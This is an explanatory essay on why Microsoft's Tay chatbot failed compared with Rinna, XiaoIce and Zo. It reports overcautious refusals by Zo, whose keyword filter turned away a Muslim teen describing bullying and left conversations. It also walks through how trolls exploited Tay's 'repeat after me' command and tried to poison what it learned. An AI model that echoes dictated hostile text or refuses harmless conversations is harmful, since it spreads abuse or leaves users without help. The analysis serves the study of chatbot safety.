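Tay's design probably did more harm than Twitter did. Tay's repeat function let any user dictate its tweets, and Microsoft's papers on Rinna and XiaoIce describe no similar function. Filtering probably mattered too, but most of the evidence for XiaoIce's filters dates from after March 2016. Twitter mainly made the results public and gave people a reason to keep trying.

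### Public replies and private chats

Most of Rinna's conversations were private chats on LINE, and many of XiaoIce's were on WeChat and QQ. If someone got a vile answer out of Rinna on LINE, nobody else saw it unless that person shared a screenshot. On Twitter, everyone could see Tay's answers at once, followers could retweet them, and other users could copy the wording that had worked. Trolling Tay was also more rewarding because it produced a public message from a Microsoft account. New America argues that without filters or competing values, a bot will focus on whatever gets the most engagement, including hatred.

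The designer Caroline Sinders, whom Ftrain quotes, called it "a large oversight" to release such a bot on a site with a history of harassment, especially of women. Tay was also on Kik and GroupMe, not only on Twitter as she said. Those apps could have provided a useful comparison, because the same bot was talking to similar people out of public view, but nobody seems to have published what Tay wrote there.

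Twitter alone can't explain Tay's failure. Rinna had already been on Twitter for about three months when Tay launched, and XiaoIce had been on Weibo, which is also public, for much longer. Differences between Japanese and English Twitter could still matter, but then the cause would again be the users rather than the public replies.

The platform also affects how much outsiders know about each bot. Reporters could search Tay's tweets for patterns, but no outsider could search XiaoIce's billions of private conversations, so some of its good reputation may reflect how few people could check what it said.

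### How Rinna chose a reply

Rinna's replies were mostly retrieval-based, chosen from a store of existing messages instead of composed word by word. Wu and colleagues filled the store with pairs of messages and answers from the web. When a user wrote something, a ranking model scored the candidate replies and returned the answer from the stored pair closest to the new message. The team also built a model that generated replies, treating the user's message as a sentence to translate and the reply as its translation.

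The ranking model considered how well the phrases in a message and an answer went together, how long the answer was, and how similar the words were in meaning. It also used a score from a neural network, which the team trained to make this quantity as large as possible:

cos(q, r+) − cos(q, r−)

Here q is the user's message, r+ is the correct answer from a stored pair, and r− is a wrong answer. The network turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow. The cosine (cos) is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training moves the message closer to its correct answer and further from the wrong one.

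This example uses invented vectors of only two numbers each. The message "I'm hungry" is (1, 0). The correct answer, "What do you want to eat?", starts at (0.8, 0.6), and the wrong answer, "My train was late", starts at (0.6, 0.8). Each vector has length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, which is 0.8 for the correct answer and 0.6 for the wrong one. Training might move the two answers to (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96). The difference would then grow from 0.2 to 0.68, and the network would score the reply about food much higher.

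The team had no ready-made wrong answers, so it used answers to other messages that had no words in common. This taught the network to distinguish relevant answers from irrelevant ones, but not decent answers from vile ones. If someone on a web forum had once answered a question about Hitler with "I love him", the network could have rated that an excellent match. This would explain why Rinna agreed with so much of what people suggested about Hitler in March 2016.

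Wu and colleagues mention no step that removed offensive pairs from the store or checked a reply before Rinna sent it. Their paper is only four pages long, so they may have left such a step out, but any filtering Microsoft did use failed to stop the Hitler replies.

Rinna did have one protection, perhaps by accident. Wu and colleagues write that all its language came from public websites. If so, LINE users could repeatedly tell Rinna to die without teaching it to say the same to others. Their account also casts doubt on the press story that Rinna became an anime fan by listening to anime fans. It could have picked up the interest from Japanese websites, which contain plenty of talk about anime, although Microsoft might also have collected some public tweets to Rinna when it gathered text from the web.

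### How XiaoIce reused conversations

Zhou and colleagues first drew XiaoIce's replies from exchanges on social networks, forums and news comments, and after the launch they began adding its own conversations with users. By May 2018 these conversations had supplied more than 30 billion pairs, and XiaoIce took 70% of its replies from them. XiaoIce therefore learned from the public on a far larger scale than Tay did, so learning from the public doesn't explain Tay's failure on its own.

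But Microsoft filtered the material before XiaoIce reused it. The team removed pairs with inappropriate content, personal information, garbled code or spelling mistakes, and kept only answers that suited XiaoIce's persona. When a message arrived, XiaoIce searched the filtered store for up to 400 candidate replies. It added up to 20 that a neural network composed word by word, and up to 400 sentences from sources such as public lectures and news reports. A ranking model scored them all, and XiaoIce picked at random from those above a set score. If it found no valid reply, or if the user's message contained improper content, it gave an editorial response, such as a suggestion to talk about something else.

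Engineers can filter a store of replies before any user sees them, which they can't do with sentences that XiaoIce's network hasn't composed yet. The network learned from the filtered store, which should have made offensive sentences less likely but could not rule them out.

The ranking model added little protection of its own because the scale used to train it had no mark for harm. The team marked replies from 0 to 2, where 0 meant that the reply was irrelevant or unsympathetic and would probably end the conversation, and 2 meant that it would delight the user and keep the conversation going. The filter's mistakes could also recur, since a bad reply that got through once could go back into the store and be used again.

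All of this describes a later version of XiaoIce than the one people compared with Tay. One of the main modules in the paper dates from July 2018. The evidence closest to March 2016 comes from that November, when Microsoft admitted to Fortune (2016) that it filtered topics, and the company may have tightened that filtering because of what happened to Tay.

### What outsiders worked out about Tay

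Microsoft published no such paper about Tay. When BuzzFeed News asked how the bot worked, the company replied, "that's part of the special sauce". Microsoft's launch publicity and Peter Lee's apology described the design only in general terms, so outsiders had to infer the rest from Tay's tweets.

Some of the filtering that Lee mentioned did exist. New America mentions prepared replies about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, found another rule that deflected questions about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. So Microsoft had anticipated some sensitive American subjects but had no filter for the Holocaust.

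Thomas's posts on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), are the most detailed outside analysis of the repeat function. He found that the first discussion of Tay on 4chan's politics board began at 11:00 on launch day. For almost six hours, the board's users tried whatever came to mind without corrupting the bot. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered "repeat after me" by chance, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. If Thomas's timeline is right, the attackers achieved little until they learned of this command.

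Thomas blamed poor software testing. He guessed that a developer had written the repeat rule early in the project and that nobody had removed it before release. Lee had blamed a failure to foresee one specific attack, but Thomas thought a routine check of Tay's features should have found the rule before anyone considered trolls. He admitted that he had no access to Tay's code or test results and might be wrong.

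Thomas was less convincing about where the rule came from. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he traced it to ALICE, an older chatbot whose hand-written rules anyone could reuse. He had found entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in a public copy of those rules, but only "repeat this" made ALICE echo the user. In that copy, ALICE responded to "repeat after me" by refusing to play word games, and the version he tried online answered with three dots. Tay may well have contained an old rule of this kind, but his evidence doesn't show that Microsoft took it from ALICE.

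### How much did Tay learn?

Nobody disputes that users dictated some of Tay's worst tweets, but people disagree about whether Tay also picked up abuse from some users and repeated it to others.

Davi Ottenheimer argued in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* that Tay had not learned to write its objectionable tweets. He looked at tens of thousands of tweets and found that users had "almost always" dictated the objectionable ones. Attackers then posted screenshots of only the final message, so that Tay seemed to have volunteered it. Ottenheimer published only a small sample, which he said was not random. He also cited The Verge in support, but the passage he quoted says only that "many" of the nastiest tweets were copies. Two years later, Metz and Collins agreed in *To give AI the gift of gab* that the failure was largely due to a simple flaw: Microsoft had programmed Tay to repeat what people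 told it.

By contrast, Walker (2016) argued in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* that Tay also drew on racist remarks when it answered other people. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, agreed in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky*. He said Tay recorded users' words, cut them up and reassembled them in private replies and public tweets, which he thought hardly counted as learning.

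To prove this, someone would have to match an offensive reply with an earlier message from a different user. Thomas first wrote that dictated phrases became part of Tay's vocabulary, but he withdrew the claim after looking for such a match and finding none.

Thomas did find an offensive reply that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas thought Tay had assembled this from a large body of text, and pointed out that a question about Christianity might have produced the same sentence with Jesus in it. If so, the words may have come from the public data Tay started with rather than from the trolls.

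Microsoft's later account gives more support to those who thought Tay had learned from its attackers. In an interview for *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (Vanian, 2018), Eric Horvitz, a senior research manager at the company, said of Tay that Microsoft "didn't plan for how it was going to perform in the open world". His staff quickly found that Tay's makers had neglected basic precautions. Vanian wrote that even cruder chatbots usually had a list of banned words, but Tay had no safeguards on the kind of data it absorbed.

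This is hard to reconcile with the precautions Lee described in his apology. Perhaps the filters covered the subjects Tay would discuss but not the text it took in. Vanian paraphrases the staff's findings, so it isn't clear how precise they were meant to be.

Other bots show that the danger was real, whatever happened inside Tay. Thomas quotes a hobbyist whose chatbot became "casually racist" within a day or two because of one vitriolic user, and still produced the occasional slur months later. Lauren Kunze, head of the chatbot company Pandorabots, said in Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* that trolls had organised on 4chan several times to corrupt the company's bot Mitsuku. She said they failed because a human supervisor had to approve anything the bot learned before it could use it with everyone. Kunze was praising her own company's product,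 but these attackers came from one of the message boards that attacked Tay, so if she is right, good design can withstand that kind of user.

### One hostile message in three designs

Suppose a user sends each bot the words "repeat after me", followed by an insult to an ethnic group.

If a user insulted Rinna, it would search its store for a similar message and return the answer paired with it. That answer might be a joke or a scolding, or something nasty if a person on the web had once replied that way. The user could not choose the words of the reply. If the paper lists all of Rinna's sources, the insult would not be added to the store either.

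XiaoIce, at least in its 2018 form, might detect the insult as improper content and give an editorial response. If it missed the insult, it would search for a reply in its filtered store and among the sentences its network composed. It was also designed to avoid echoing people, and Zhou and colleagues treated a reply that only repeated the user's words as a cue to change the subject. The exchange might later become a candidate for the store, but the filter could still catch it then.

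Tay would recognise the command and post the insult under its own name. Apparently no ranking model or topic filter could stop this. Tay may also have kept the words for later use, though this part is still disputed.

Tay's repeat function was a mistake because it let users control what the bot said, not because it was a command. XiaoIce had about 230 skills, and users could start some of them with a keyword or a command, such as a request for the weather. The weather skill was safe because Microsoft controlled the reply.

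### Zo, the cautious successor

In December 2016 Microsoft tried again in English with Zo, another bot with the persona of a teenage girl. Zo comes closest to a test of stricter filtering on a similar public. BuzzFeed News reported that it had the same "technological backbone" as Tay, although Microsoft called Zo's technology more evolved. Zo refused to discuss politics or racism from the beginning (BloombergQuint, *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*).

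Besides changing the filters, Microsoft released Zo on only one messaging app, Kik. Fortune (2016) found the reason unclear, but Entrepreneur later attributed the choice to Tay's public failure on Twitter. Horvitz told Vanian that the company now introduced its bots slowly and watched how they behaved as their audiences grew. Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. So Zo's survival can't be credited to its filters alone. But Zo later joined Twitter and lasted there without a collapse like Tay's, which is further evidence that the platform was not decisive.

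The filters did not always work. In July 2017 a BuzzFeed News reporter sent Zo the name of the politician Sarah Palin, and it declined to discuss politics. The reporter then asked about healthcare. According to Neowin, Zo replied, in only its fourth message, that the "far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent". The question presumably got through because healthcare was not a forbidden subject, and any check on the reply missed it. A simple list of banned words might have failed because Zo had misspelled "Quran". In another conversation Zo called Windows "spyware".

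Microsoft said such replies were rare and that it had taken action to prevent more of them. More than a year after Tay, the company still explained the problem with an offensive remark about a religion in terms of engagement, telling BuzzFeed News that such replies wouldn't encourage people to keep talking to Zo.

Quartz's writer, who chatted with Zo on and off for more than a year, complained of the opposite, that Zo refused harmless conversations. When she told it, "I get bullied sometimes", it replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she added that she was bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It brushed her off when she mentioned that a song had played at her bar mitzvah, but it chatted readily about going to church on Sunday. If she persisted with a forbidden subject, Zo left the conversation, in one case with "like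 im better than u bye".

The filter seems to have reacted to particular words wherever they appeared, so it could not distinguish an attack on Muslims from a Muslim teenager asking for comfort. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) argues that chatbots handle race badly partly because language software concentrates on the form of sentences, and partly because the databases behind it contain biased material. Banning a word hides the biased material and makes the focus on form more harmful to the people the word describes.

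Microsoft told Quartz that it was using "checks and balances to protect [Zo] from exploitation", but would not explain why "bar mitzvah" set off the filter. Soon after Quartz asked for comment, Zo began trying to change the subject when someone mentioned Jews or Arabs, though it still left the conversation if the user kept going. Microsoft withdrew Zo from Twitter, Skype and Kik in March 2019 and from its remaining platforms by that September.
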